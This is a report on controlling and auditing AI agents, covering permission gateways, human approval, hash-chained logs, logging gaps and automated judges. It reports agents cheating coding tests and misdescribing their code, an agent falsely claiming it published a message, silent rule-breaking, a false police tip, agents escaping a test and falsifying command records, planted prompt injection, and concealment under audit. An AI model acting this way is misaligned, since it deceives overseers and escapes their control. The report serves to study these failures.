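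Hardy thought that ordinary access lists couldn't solve the problem. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) compared a runtime built around such tokens with a gateway that uses access lists. Both applied the same eight requirements, including that text from outside never creates a permission and that each permission names the caller, the action and the resource. Both blocked all 18 scripted attacks and completed all 25 legitimate workflows. On 24 further tasks with a live DeepSeek model, the attacker reached four goals without these controls, while both designs blocked all the attacker's calls.

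These results suggest that the precision of the permissions matters more than whether they are tokens or lists. But Liu derived the permissions for the live tasks from reference solutions, which a real company doesn't have. Liu also acknowledges that permissions this strict can block legitimate variations.

### Approved destinations and what goes to them

A permission may restrict where an agent sends information but not what it sends. If an assistant is allowed to email forty suppliers, a rule about recipients won't stop it from sending one supplier another's prices. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested this with a coding agent whose tasks included uploading status reports to an approved service. Some runs included planted text meant to make the agent disclose a secret or change a protected file. The researchers measured harm by examining the resulting files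 and messages rather than the controls' logs.

| Controls | Harmful attack runs, first set (of 14) | Ordinary runs completed (of 8) | Harmful attack runs, larger set (of 36) | Ordinary runs completed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Check on tool calls, including destinations | 2 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Containment without network access | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Both, with delivery to approved destinations | 2 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
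| The same, with a check on contents | 0 | 8 | 2 | 24 |

Containment prevented all the observed harm, but it stopped every ordinary task that needed the network. When the system resumed delivering messages to the approved service, the useful reports arrived, along with some of the secrets. Checking the messages' contents stopped all the leaks in the first set, but not all of those in the larger set.

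In a follow-up, Singh and Srinivasa allowed only a few exact messages. The system then refused both attacks, but it also refused both harmless reports because their formatting differed slightly from the approved text. After each refusal, the agent wrongly reported that it had published the message. A revised rule that ignored formatting differences let both harmless reports through and still refused the attacks. This worked because the approved content was one fixed public message, but few business emails are that predictable.

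The study used one locally run model and a small number of tasks that Singh and Srinivasa wrote themselves, so its percentages wouldn't carry over to other systems. But one counterexample is enough to show that approving a destination doesn't mean approving what an agent sends there. Approval can also become outdated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reported that the 2025 ForcedLeak flaw could have let outsiders obtain customer data from Salesforce's Agentforce because the platform's list of trusted addresses still included an expired domain.

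### Five requirements for a procurement agent

Companies usually start from broad requirements, not from rules about tool calls. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) considers a hypothetical company whose agent compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. Koch rates how well a system could enforce each of the company's five requirements while the agent works.

| Requirement | Enforceable at run time | Main controls |
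|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive purchase orders | High | A restricted vendor directory, and a check of the vendor before each order |
| Purchases above 5,000 euros need human approval | High | A gate that compares the amount with the threshold and waits for approval |
| The agent can access only the systems that procurement needs | High to medium | Narrow credentials, and authorisation of each tool and action |
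| The ranking of suppliers stays fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions |
| Someone can attribute and replay every action that changes something | Medium to high | Logging during the run, with storage and review afterwards |

The 5,000-euro rule works because the system has the amount before the order goes out, the comparison leaves no room for interpretation, and a mistaken order is hard to undo. But an agent that orders the same goods in two lots of 3,000 euros each never reaches the threshold, so the company probably also wants a rule about the total.

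A permission check cannot determine whether a ranking is "fair and contestable," because the facts available before the purchase order don't settle either matter. A ranking may be unfair because of how the agent weighed price against delivery time, and people can reasonably disagree about the right weights. Whether a supplier can contest the ranking depends on what happens after the agent produces it. Koch therefore assigns the requirement to design, audit and human review.

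A company could replace a broad requirement with a rule that is easier to check, such as "obtain three quotes before every order". A gateway can enforce that rule, but the agent could collect three quotes each time and still favour the same supplier for a bad reason. Koch warns about narrowing a broad requirement into a misleading rule of thumb. The paper proposes a method without testing it on a real deployment, but its distinction between the five requirements follows fairly directly from which facts a system has before it acts.

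### Turning plain language into rules

Few finance managers can write rules in Cedar, so AWS lets customers describe a rule in English. A language model translates the description into Cedar, and software then checks the result. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises customers to be precise, for example by writing "less than $10,000" instead of "reasonable".

The checking software converts the rules into mathematical formulas and can prove facts about every possible request, where ordinary testing covers only a sample. AWS gives four kinds of findings:

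- A rule can never match, for example because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum".
- A rule always allows an action, for example because it covers orders of at least 100 items and also orders of fewer than 100.
- One rule cancels another. If a permit covers refunds to gold customers below 100 dollars and a forbid covers all their refunds below 500, the permit has no effect.
- A new version allows more than the old one. In AWS's example, an edit adds a condition and looks stricter, but it allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the previous version refused.

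These proofs are useful because people often miss such errors when they read the rules. But they only compare rules with each other or with the list of tools, not with what the customer wanted. For example, in *Understanding Cedar policies*, from AWS's documentation, the stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule beneath it allows only amounts below $500. The gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500, even though it meets the requirement. None of the four checks would detect this mismatch, because the rule is valid, can match, and conflicts with nothing.

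To prove more, someone has to write down the intention in a form that a program can compare with the policy. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, do this with "floors", requests that the policy must allow, and "ceilings", limits on what it may allow. If A(P) is the set of requests that policy P allows, F the floor and C the ceiling for one kind of action, the software checks that

F ⊆ A(P) ⊆ C.

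When a check fails, the software can usually produce a specific request that shows the error, and a language model then revises the policy. Vatsa and colleagues supplied the checks for 221 tasks, and the system found a policy that passed in every one. In a different set of 200 cases, the system had to work out the checks from the written requirements, with a reviewer approving each small piece. Its policy was equivalent to an independently prepared one in 178 of those cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policy directly.

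The floors and ceilings are themselves translations, so they can still be wrong. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a policy that lets band members download the tracks of a new album. If the reviewer accepts a reading in which "band member" means a member of any band, every later check will confirm that the policy implements that reading, and none will detect that the reading is wrong.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 one attempt at writing a policy for each of 375 sets of requirements. More than 97% of each model's policies were valid Cedar, but only 33.6% of GPT-6 Astra's and 30.7% of Claude Opus 5's passed all the checks on meaning. Smaller models they trained for the task reached at most 48%.

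One requirement from their data, which resembles the rules for the payments assistant, lets finance managers pay only during business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the request comes from the company's network. A natural way to write this is one permit rule for approved invoices during business hours and another for requests from the company's network. The exception was supposed to lift only the approval condition, but Cedar allows a request if any permit rule matches, so a manager on the network could also pay at midnight.

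These requirements combine several conditions and exceptions, which makes them harder than a simple spending limit. Models may do much better one sentence at a time. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) studied translation into a different policy format and found that the output was faithful to the original for 95.7% of 714 sentences. But it also reports that when the developers of an earlier system planted errors in correct policies, their automated tests caught only 9.2% of those errors.

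*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) also concludes that the main difficulty is interpreting the original text, not writing the code. A customer can reduce the risk by checking decisions as well as rules. A finance manager who can't read Cedar can still say whether a payment of exactly 10,000 euros, or one from the office at midnight, should go through.

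### Human approval as a permission

A company can also require a person's consent as one condition of a permission, as in Koch's 5,000-euro rule. Saltzer and Schroeder called such a requirement a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access and that creates an opportunity for human judgment. For example, the clerk may know that the packaging supplier never invoices twice in a week, which isn't in any written rule.

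Approval should be required in addition to other permissions. In Liu's design, an approval can't make up for a missing permission, so a clerk who clicks "yes" still can't send money to an account outside the supplier file. Each approval applies to one exact request, expires, and works only once, which prevents the agent from changing the amount afterwards. But a valid approval record doesn't show that anyone reviewed the request. Requiring two approvals may not help if the rule only counts them. AWS notes that its counting rules can't establish that events came from different people, so one clerk could satisfy such a rule by approving twice.

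The best evidence on how carefully people review agents' requests comes from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

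Anthropic was making the case for its own classifier, and the testers may have been careless because they had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, and prefers to apply least privilege by running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

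In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this is weaker evidence of fatigue than what users do to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule to allow certain shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Frequent requests for approval can therefore leave an agent with more permissions than it had before.

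People are more critical when they have something substantial to judge. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, although some may simply have preferred another approach. A clerk who reviews three large payments a day is in a better position to judge each one than a programmer who clicks through a hundred commands, but Anthropic's experiment tested only commands.

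The information on the approval screen also matters. If it reads "Pay 8,400 euros to the packaging supplier?", the clerk who asked for that payment will agree, and the thief gets the money. If it shows that the account differs from the one on file, the clerk has a reason to stop, although a rule could have refused that payment without asking anyone. Approval is more useful when the supplier might have changed banks, because the gateway can't verify that the new account is genuine, but the clerk can phone the supplier on the number already on file.

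## What logs can prove

When the real supplier calls about an unpaid invoice a month after the thief got the money, permissions can no longer prevent the loss, and the company needs to find out what the assistant did. Vendors promise that their logs will show this, but a log is good evidence only if it has five properties, and it can have any one of them without the others.

| Property | Question | A log that has this property but lacks another |
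|---|---|---|
| Complete | Does it include every relevant action? | Every payment is in a spreadsheet that anyone can edit |
| Unaltered | Are the entries as the software first wrote them? | Nobody has changed an entry, but payments outside the gateway are missing |
| Attributable | Does each entry show who acted, and for whom? | The assistant signed each entry, but the entries contain only numeric codes |
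| Intelligible | Can a reviewer tell what happened? | The entries are in clear English, but the clerk and the assistant share a login |
| Read | Has anyone looked at it? | An accountant reads the log every Friday, after someone has deleted Thursday's entries |

Cryptography can help a lot with the second property and somewhat with the third. The other three depend on where the recorder sits, what it records, and how much time people spend on the results.

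### A chain of four entries

A tamper-evident log is a record built so that people can detect later changes to its entries. The usual method is a hash chain. The software computes a fingerprint of each entry with a hash function, as in attestation, and includes the previous entry's fingerprint in the calculation. If eₙ is the text of entry n and H is the hash function, the fingerprint is

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ),

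where ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces end to end. The morning of the forged invoice might look like this, with invented four-character fingerprints instead of the much longer real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, search the mailbox for today's invoices | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 09:03, pay 8,400 euros to the account ending in 4417 | 3fa1 | b27c |
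| 3 | 09:04, tell the clerk that the supplier has its money | b27c | 90de |
| 4 | 09:20, pay 1,600 euros to the printing firm | 90de | 5c18 |

Suppose an employee wants to hide the mistake and changes the account in entry 2 to the supplier's real one, which ends in 2205. Anyone who recalculates entry 2's fingerprint now gets 71f4 instead of b27c. The employee can overwrite b27c as well, but entry 3's fingerprint depends on it, so the employee has to change that too, and then entry 4's. The chain is then consistent again, but it ends in a60b instead of 5c18. An auditor who copied down 5c18 that evening will notice the difference. If nobody kept a copy, the log contains no sign of the forgery.

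Signatures make the forgery harder. The platform signs each fingerprint with a private key, and it can give the customer the signed entry as a receipt. An employee who can edit the database but doesn't have the key can't sign the new fingerprints. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose company keeps a ledger of this kind, acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could rewrite the history and sign it again. The chain wouldn't prevent this, but anyone with an earlier export could show that the history had changed. A customer who worries about the vendor should therefore export the log regularly and keep the copies somewhere the vendor can't reach. Oswal and Cadeddu's customers can check an export with a tool that doesn't rely on the vendor's systems.

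Cutting entries off the end of a log is easier than altering one in the middle. If the last of four entries is removed, the first three still form a valid chain, and only someone who knows the last fingerprint or the number of entries can tell that one is missing. Similarly, an export can leave out entries even if every entry it contains is genuine. Oswal and Cadeddu corrected a mistake on this point, and they now hold that an export has to state which period it covers and whether it is complete. If the software can't determine whether it is complete, the export has to be marked as incomplete.

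These checks cannot detect an action that never reached the log. If the assistant also paid 3,000 euros to another account at 09:10, using a route that bypasses the gateway, an auditor would still find the same four entries, with matching fingerprints and valid signatures. The numbering would have no gap because the software never assigned a number to that payment.

### AgentBound's receipts

Entry 2 shows a payment but not why the platform allowed it. An investigator would want to know whether the supplier-file rule existed that morning or somebody added it after the fraud. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a receipt that would show this.

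In the AgentBound design, a service checks each action an agent proposes, such as launching an advertising campaign, against three sets of rules before the action takes effect. The first set covers what the agent is authorized to do. The second is a signed list of the owner's rules for the agent, called a constitution. The third comes from the site that will carry out the action, and describes what the action changes and whether anyone can reverse it. The service applies the strictest of the three verdicts.

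| Part of the receipt | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent proposed | Launch a campaign |
| Governance | Which delegation and which versions of the rules applied | Delegation d-118, version 3 of the constitution |
| Judgments | The verdict under each set of rules | Permit under the delegation, review under the constitution |
| Outcome | The combined decision | Review, with human approval required |
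| Signatures | The agent's signature, then the service's over the whole receipt | Both |

The receipt also contains a hash of the constitution, which an auditor can use to confirm that an old copy is the right one. The auditor checks the signatures, retrieves the rules the receipt refers to, and applies them to the recorded action. If the result differs from the recorded outcome, the service made a mistake or somebody tampered with it. An auditor can't do this check with an ordinary log entry that reads "allowed".

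The double signature improves attribution. If only the service signed, a dishonest operator could invent an action and blame it on the agent. The agent's signature prevents this as long as the operator doesn't hold the agent's key. If one vendor runs both the agent and the service, it probably holds both keys, and the second signature adds little.

Like a gateway's log, the receipt proves what the service decided but not what happened as a result, because the service writes it when it has evaluated the action. The auditor also recalculates the decision without questioning the rules, so a payment to a thief passes if the constitution has no rule about accounts.

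Kaul and colleagues assume that nobody has stolen the keys, that every consequential action passes through the service, and that the receipts are stored in a tamper-evident ledger. They have described a benchmark for AgentBound but haven't published results, so how often AgentBound makes the right decision in practice is unknown.

### What the bank's record adds

Comparing the log with the bank's record can reveal missing entries as well as unregistered agents. The bank records payments for its own purposes, and neither the assistant nor the platform can edit its entries. To escape notice, the same false account of a payment would have to appear in both records.

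| Platform's log | Bank's record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 8,400 euros to 4417 | 8,400 euros to 4417 | The payment took place as logged |
| 8,400 euros to 4417 | Nothing | The bank refused the payment or hasn't processed it yet |
| Nothing | 3,000 euros to another account | The payment bypassed the recorder, or the recorder failed |
| 8,400 euros to 2205 | 8,400 euros to 4417 | Someone altered the log, or some software changed the payment on its way |

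The third row is the case that the hash chain missed. The first row is still a fraud because the payment went to a thief, and the two records agree because both are accurate. To detect the fraud, someone has to compare the account that was paid with the supplier file.

A second record is independent only if it has a different source. If the platform copies its log to the customer's own storage, the copy protects against later changes but has the same omissions as the original. Many of an agent's actions also leave no outside record. When an agent reads a file on the company's own system, for example, the platform's log may be the only evidence.

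### Two Microsoft logs with missing entries

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, can summarise a customer's files. An audit log normally records that Copilot read the file on the user's behalf. On 4 July 2025 a researcher at Pistachio, a security training company, was testing a product that relied on this log and found that Copilot sometimes read a file and returned its contents without leaving an entry. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, this could happen by chance in ordinary use.

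Microsoft released a full fix in August. The researcher says that Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but declined to give it a CVE, the public identifier for a known software flaw. The researcher quotes Microsoft as explaining that it issues CVEs when customers need to take action, and that this fix would reach them automatically. In a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to disclose the problem to customers. The researcher later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

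Microsoft's reasoning applies to the period after the fix, when customers had nothing to install, but not to older log entries. Someone investigating a leak from early 2025 who finds no record that Copilot read a certain file could easily conclude that it didn't, and only a notice from Microsoft would have warned them against this. This account comes from the researcher, but the point about old logs holds whatever Microsoft's motives were.

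The second case concerns Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports that Datadog, which sells monitoring software, made changes to a test agent and waited 24 hours for the entries to appear. Four kinds of administrative event that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged were missing:

- changes to how an agent checks who its users are
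- changes to the logging of an agent's conversations
- sharing an agent with other users
- publishing a new version of an agent.

A company could therefore have had no record that someone had opened an agent to anonymous users. It is particularly awkward if someone turns off the conversation log and no other log shows this, because the company then can't tell from its logs whether a month was quiet or just unrecorded.

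Datadog reported the gap on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "important" and fixed it by 5 October, and Datadog's tests that month found all four events in the log. Microsoft said logging for a fifth event Datadog had reported was working as intended, and corrected the documentation. In November, two of the four events were missing again, and in December Microsoft said another fix was coming. In January, one of the two sometimes appeared. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. When Knowles published the account eight days later, both events were still being logged inconsistently.

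Better cryptography would not have helped in either case, since a hash chain protects only the entries that exist. The Copilot Studio case also shows that a successful test of a log can become outdated. Datadog's October result was accurate, but within about a month it no longer described the product.

### What MCP and EU law require

MCP, the standard behind most tool calls, does not specify what a log must contain. Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that the protocol has no built-in standards for tracing and logging. Its July 2026 release added support for a company to control centrally, through its identity provider, which agents may connect to which systems. This gives the company a list of permitted connections, but not a history of what the agents did with them.

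The November 2025 version of the specification recommended that clients log tool use for auditing and defined a format for servers' diagnostic messages. It didn't define an audit record, so it left open which details to keep, who keeps them and for how long. The implementations that the NSA found to lack logs can therefore still conform to the standard.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires logs only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the assistant probably falls outside these duties. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation that uses the system to keep the logs under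 their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months is long enough to investigate a supplier's complaint made after a month, but perhaps not a fraud discovered in the annual accounts.

These articles don't require a hash chain or an independent second record. Article 26 requires organisations to monitor their high-risk systems, but it doesn't specify how often someone has to read the logs.

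Under the original text, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Sales material may still use the original dates, so a buyer should check a vendor's stated deadline against the current consolidated text of the Act.

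### Making sense of the entries

An old entry can become hard to understand even if nobody changes it. If the company expands its definition of "supplier payment" to include refunds, a reader can no longer tell from last year's entries alone what that label covered at the time. Oswal and Cadeddu deal with this by giving each definition a permanent version and linking every entry to the version that applied.

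Work that several agents share is harder to reconstruct. If one agent reads the invoice, another checks the order and a third pays, each may have a clear log. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework, points out that no single log captures how they reached the decision. A human reviewer has to piece it together from the agents' contexts and the handoffs between them.

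Investigators also want to know why an agent did something, and a language model will readily generate a reason. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a platform can record that text too. Like the model's closing message to the clerk, this text is weaker evidence than the recorded action, because nothing in the runtime forces it to match what led to the call. According to the same framework, a model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it acts on. For some tasks, however, certain content has to appear in the reasoning because the model can't solve them otherwise.

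*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared what agents did with how they described it. The agents worked on 20 small coding tasks in an isolated environment. The researchers recorded every action and kept the record outside that environment, where the agents couldn't change it. Some agents cheated by writing code that passed the tests but broke the specification. Their reasoning almost always showed they recognised the conflict, yet only 30% of the cheating agents explained it clearly, and more than a fifth described the offending code as if it followed the specification. Kimi K3 explained the conflict clearly in 84% of its cheating episodes and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none.

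In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents had to recommend a vendor under a rule that required certification. Of the 6,743 recommendations that broke the rule, 96% mentioned the rule in the stated reasoning. The other 4%, about 270 cases, justified the choice by cost, quality or delivery alone, so someone who read only the reasoning would have found nothing to question. The share of violations that were silent in this way ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% between models and was not related to how often a model broke the rule. Mistral Small had the second-best record of compliance but the highest share of silent violations. A company that picks a model because it rarely breaks rules may therefore get one whose violations are harder to spot.

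These results suggest using stated reasons to find problems, but not to rule them out. If the assistant's reasoning includes "this account isn't in the supplier file, but the email says to use it", an investigator has a useful lead, and 96% is a high enough share to make the text worth recording. Reasoning that mentions no problem gives little reassurance, so the investigator should look at the account number in the payment call and the text of the email the assistant read before making that call.

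### Recorded but unread

On 18 July 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages in an automated test, and that one page had a police form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

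Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was logged, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ), and the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police searched the website's records after Anthropic told them about the tip, and found it there, labeled as spam. This second, independent record confirmed Anthropic's account, but it hadn't alerted anyone either. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the 9 October report that disclosed the incident, says that the cases it covers had minimal real-world impact. For this tip, that seems to be due more to the spam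 label than to human supervision.

Logs are hard to review mainly because there are so many of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search earlier that year for cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and it disclosed three incidents in July. This search had left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident from January.

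Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, roughly 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others of similar or greater severity. No human team could read 9.2 million transcripts, so when people say an agent's logs have been reviewed, they will increasingly mean that a model reviewed them.

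Even that is expensive. In July 2026, METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and a message board with about 1.2 million pieces of files. METR spent roughly 400,000 dollars on using AI to analyse them, and the investigators still had doubts about whether their AI was giving them a true account. A payments assistant produces far less text, and a company can read all of its payment calls. But somebody has to be responsible for comparing them with the bank's record, or the payment to 4417 may go unnoticed until the supplier calls.

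### When more auditing leads to better hiding

A company that can't read everything can check a random sample. Economists have long argued that rare checks are enough to deter violations if the penalty is large, because a potential offender compares the gain with the expected penalty. But in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) find that if an AI agent can hide its violations, more auditing deters some and makes the rest better hidden.

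The logic fits into a short formula. Let g be the agent's gain from a violation, c the cost of the effort it puts into concealment, p(c) the chance that an audit still finds the violation after that effort, S the penalty, and q the share of runs that the company audits. The violation is worth

g − c − q · p(c) · S

to the agent, and the agent complies if this is negative for every possible level of concealment. So the company has to audit at least

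(g − c) / (p(c) · S)

of the runs, for whichever c makes this fraction largest.

In a made-up example, one agent gains 5 from a violation and another gains 10. The penalty is 40. Each agent can give up 4 to hide its violation, which lowers the chance that an audit finds it from 100% to 20%.

| Share of runs audited | Agent that gains 5 | Agent that gains 10 | Chance of catching a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
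| 10% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 10% |
| 20% | Complies | Violates and hides it | 4% |

With twice as many audits, there are half as many violations, but the company now catches only 4% of those that remain, so reported violations fall by more than actual ones. Gans and Holden also find that an agent that continues to violate can do more harm to outsiders, since the concealment may itself do damage.

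The company can still deter the second agent by auditing slightly more than 75% of runs or by raising the penalty above 150. Neither works if the agent can erase all the evidence for the same cost of 4, because p(c) is then zero and the penalty never applies. The violation is then worth 6 to the agent no matter how often the company audits.

Rare random audits can deter every kind of agent in the model under three conditions. The evidence must survive attempts to hide it. The agent must be unable to find out in advance whether it will be audited, because no penalty deters an agent that knows no audit is coming. And the penalty must be able to exceed the loss of the task's reward. Otherwise, an agent with an impossible task loses nothing by trying to cheat, unless it would earn credit for stopping.

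Gans and Holden apply this to the Hugging Face incident. The agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, although OpenAI's grading software didn't make one, and some of them worked out ways to falsify a record of their commands. The evidence of the main violation survived these attempts. Gans and Holden argue that the penalty was too small, because the agents expected disqualification at most, and that the agents had reason to find out how they would be graded, because the method was fixed in advance.

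The model assumes that an agent understands the audits and penalties, estimates the odds correctly and chooses the option with the highest expected payoff. It also assumes that the provider commits to random audits and sets the penalties through the agent's training objective. Gans and Holden caution that a stated penalty need not change how a real agent ranks its options, and that an agent may give up nothing to conceal its actions if it uses the provider's resources to do so. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, rightly stresses that the result is a theoretical prediction, not a measured failure rate.

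The coding experiment only partly supports the assumptions. A third of the cheating agents in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* considered whether anyone would catch them, which is the calculation the model describes. But a threat of review deterred only one AI model, while a single sentence stating the rule ended the cheating in all of them. Some violations apparently come from unclear instructions rather than from weighing the odds of getting caught, and in those cases clarifying the rule takes less work than an audit.

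A company that rents its model doesn't write the training objective, so it can't set the penalty, but it can influence the other two conditions. For the payments assistant, this means storing the log where neither the model nor the runtime can change old entries and, after the payments have gone out, choosing at random which days to compare with the bank's record.

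## How well harmful behaviour can be detected

A careful reader might notice something wrong with the forged invoice, but nobody has time to read everything an agent reads and does. Vendors therefore sell judges that do this reading automatically. A judge can search records afterwards, as Claude did with Anthropic's transcripts, or run at a checkpoint and allow or block an action before it happens.

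### From a score to a decision

Most judges produce a numerical score. In Ray's experiments, language models rated each proposed action from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (a clear violation). The checkpoint blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Some products let the customer choose the threshold. In June 2026, AWS announced a service that returns scores between 0 and 1 and leaves the decision to the customer, according to AI Radar's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026).

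Suppose the company tests a judge on 1,000 of the assistant's emails, 100 of which contain personal data. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Threshold | Emails with personal data that get out (of 100) | Harmless emails blocked (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 35 | 9 |
| 50 | 10 | 72 |
| 20 | 2 | 270 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 20 cuts the miss rate from 35% to 2% but raises the false-block rate from 1% to 30%. No threshold avoids both errors, because the judge scores some harmless emails as more suspicious than some harmful ones.

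The judge in Anthropic's Claude Code handles this trade-off in two stages. A quick first stage, instructed to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in employees' real work and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged, which cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real incidents. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

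Researchers often compare judges by AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of violations caught against the share of harmless items blocked, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every violation scores higher than every harmless item.

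Ray ran 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks and attacks. Of these, 97 were ordinary users' requests and 35 were attackers' goals. The AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, so even the best judge rated the ordinary request as more suspicious in about one in seven pairings of a request with an attacker's goal. Larger models weren't consistently better.

This test was harder in one respect than a real checkpoint's job, because the judges read only the instruction, without the tool call or what led to it, and some attackers' goals read like normal requests. On 60 written-out tool calls that Ray also used, a model with 7 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.98 and one with 32 billion reached 0.998. A buyer who sees an AUC in a brochure should therefore ask what the judge had to tell apart. The AUC also doesn't show how many harmless actions the judge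 blocks at the threshold the customer will use. Three of Ray's judges had AUCs of about 0.81 but differed visibly at low false-block rates.

### Rare harm and long tasks

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls, of which 100 are harmful. A judge that catches 95% of the harmful calls and falsely flags 1% of the rest would raise 95 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1 alert in 106 would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be just under 0.01%.

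A judge that misses more harmful behaviour can produce a higher share of real alerts. At the rates for Anthropic's two-stage judge, 83 of about 4,080 alerts would be real, or 1 in 49.

Test sets usually contain far more attacks than real traffic does, which hides the problem. *ADR* (2026) uses a benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious (13.9%), and describes this balance as realistic for a company. On those tasks, the judge that catches 95% of attacks and falsely flags 1% of harmless tasks would produce about 40 real alerts and 3 false ones. More than nine in ten alerts would be real, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed.

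False alarms matter most when a person has to investigate each one. If the checkpoint just blocks the action, a false alarm may waste only a little work. When Anthropic's judge blocks an action, the coding agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. The software stops the agent and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Long tasks give a judge more opportunities to fail. If it misses each violation with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n violations gets through is

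1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If a judge misses 1% of violating steps and a task contains 50 of them, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, assuming its errors are independent. If they are not independent, the chance could be as low as 1%, when the violations are near-copies and the judge treats them alike, or as high as 50%, when no two misses ever occur in the same task. Similarly, a judge that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless steps would interrupt about 39% of harmless 50-step tasks if its errors are independent.

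### What the judge gets to read

Ray proves that for any given information, there is a best possible trade-off between missing harmful behaviour and blocking harmless behaviour. No voting scheme, second opinion or other wrapper that uses the same information can beat it. The proof applies Neyman and Pearson's 1933 result on statistical tests.

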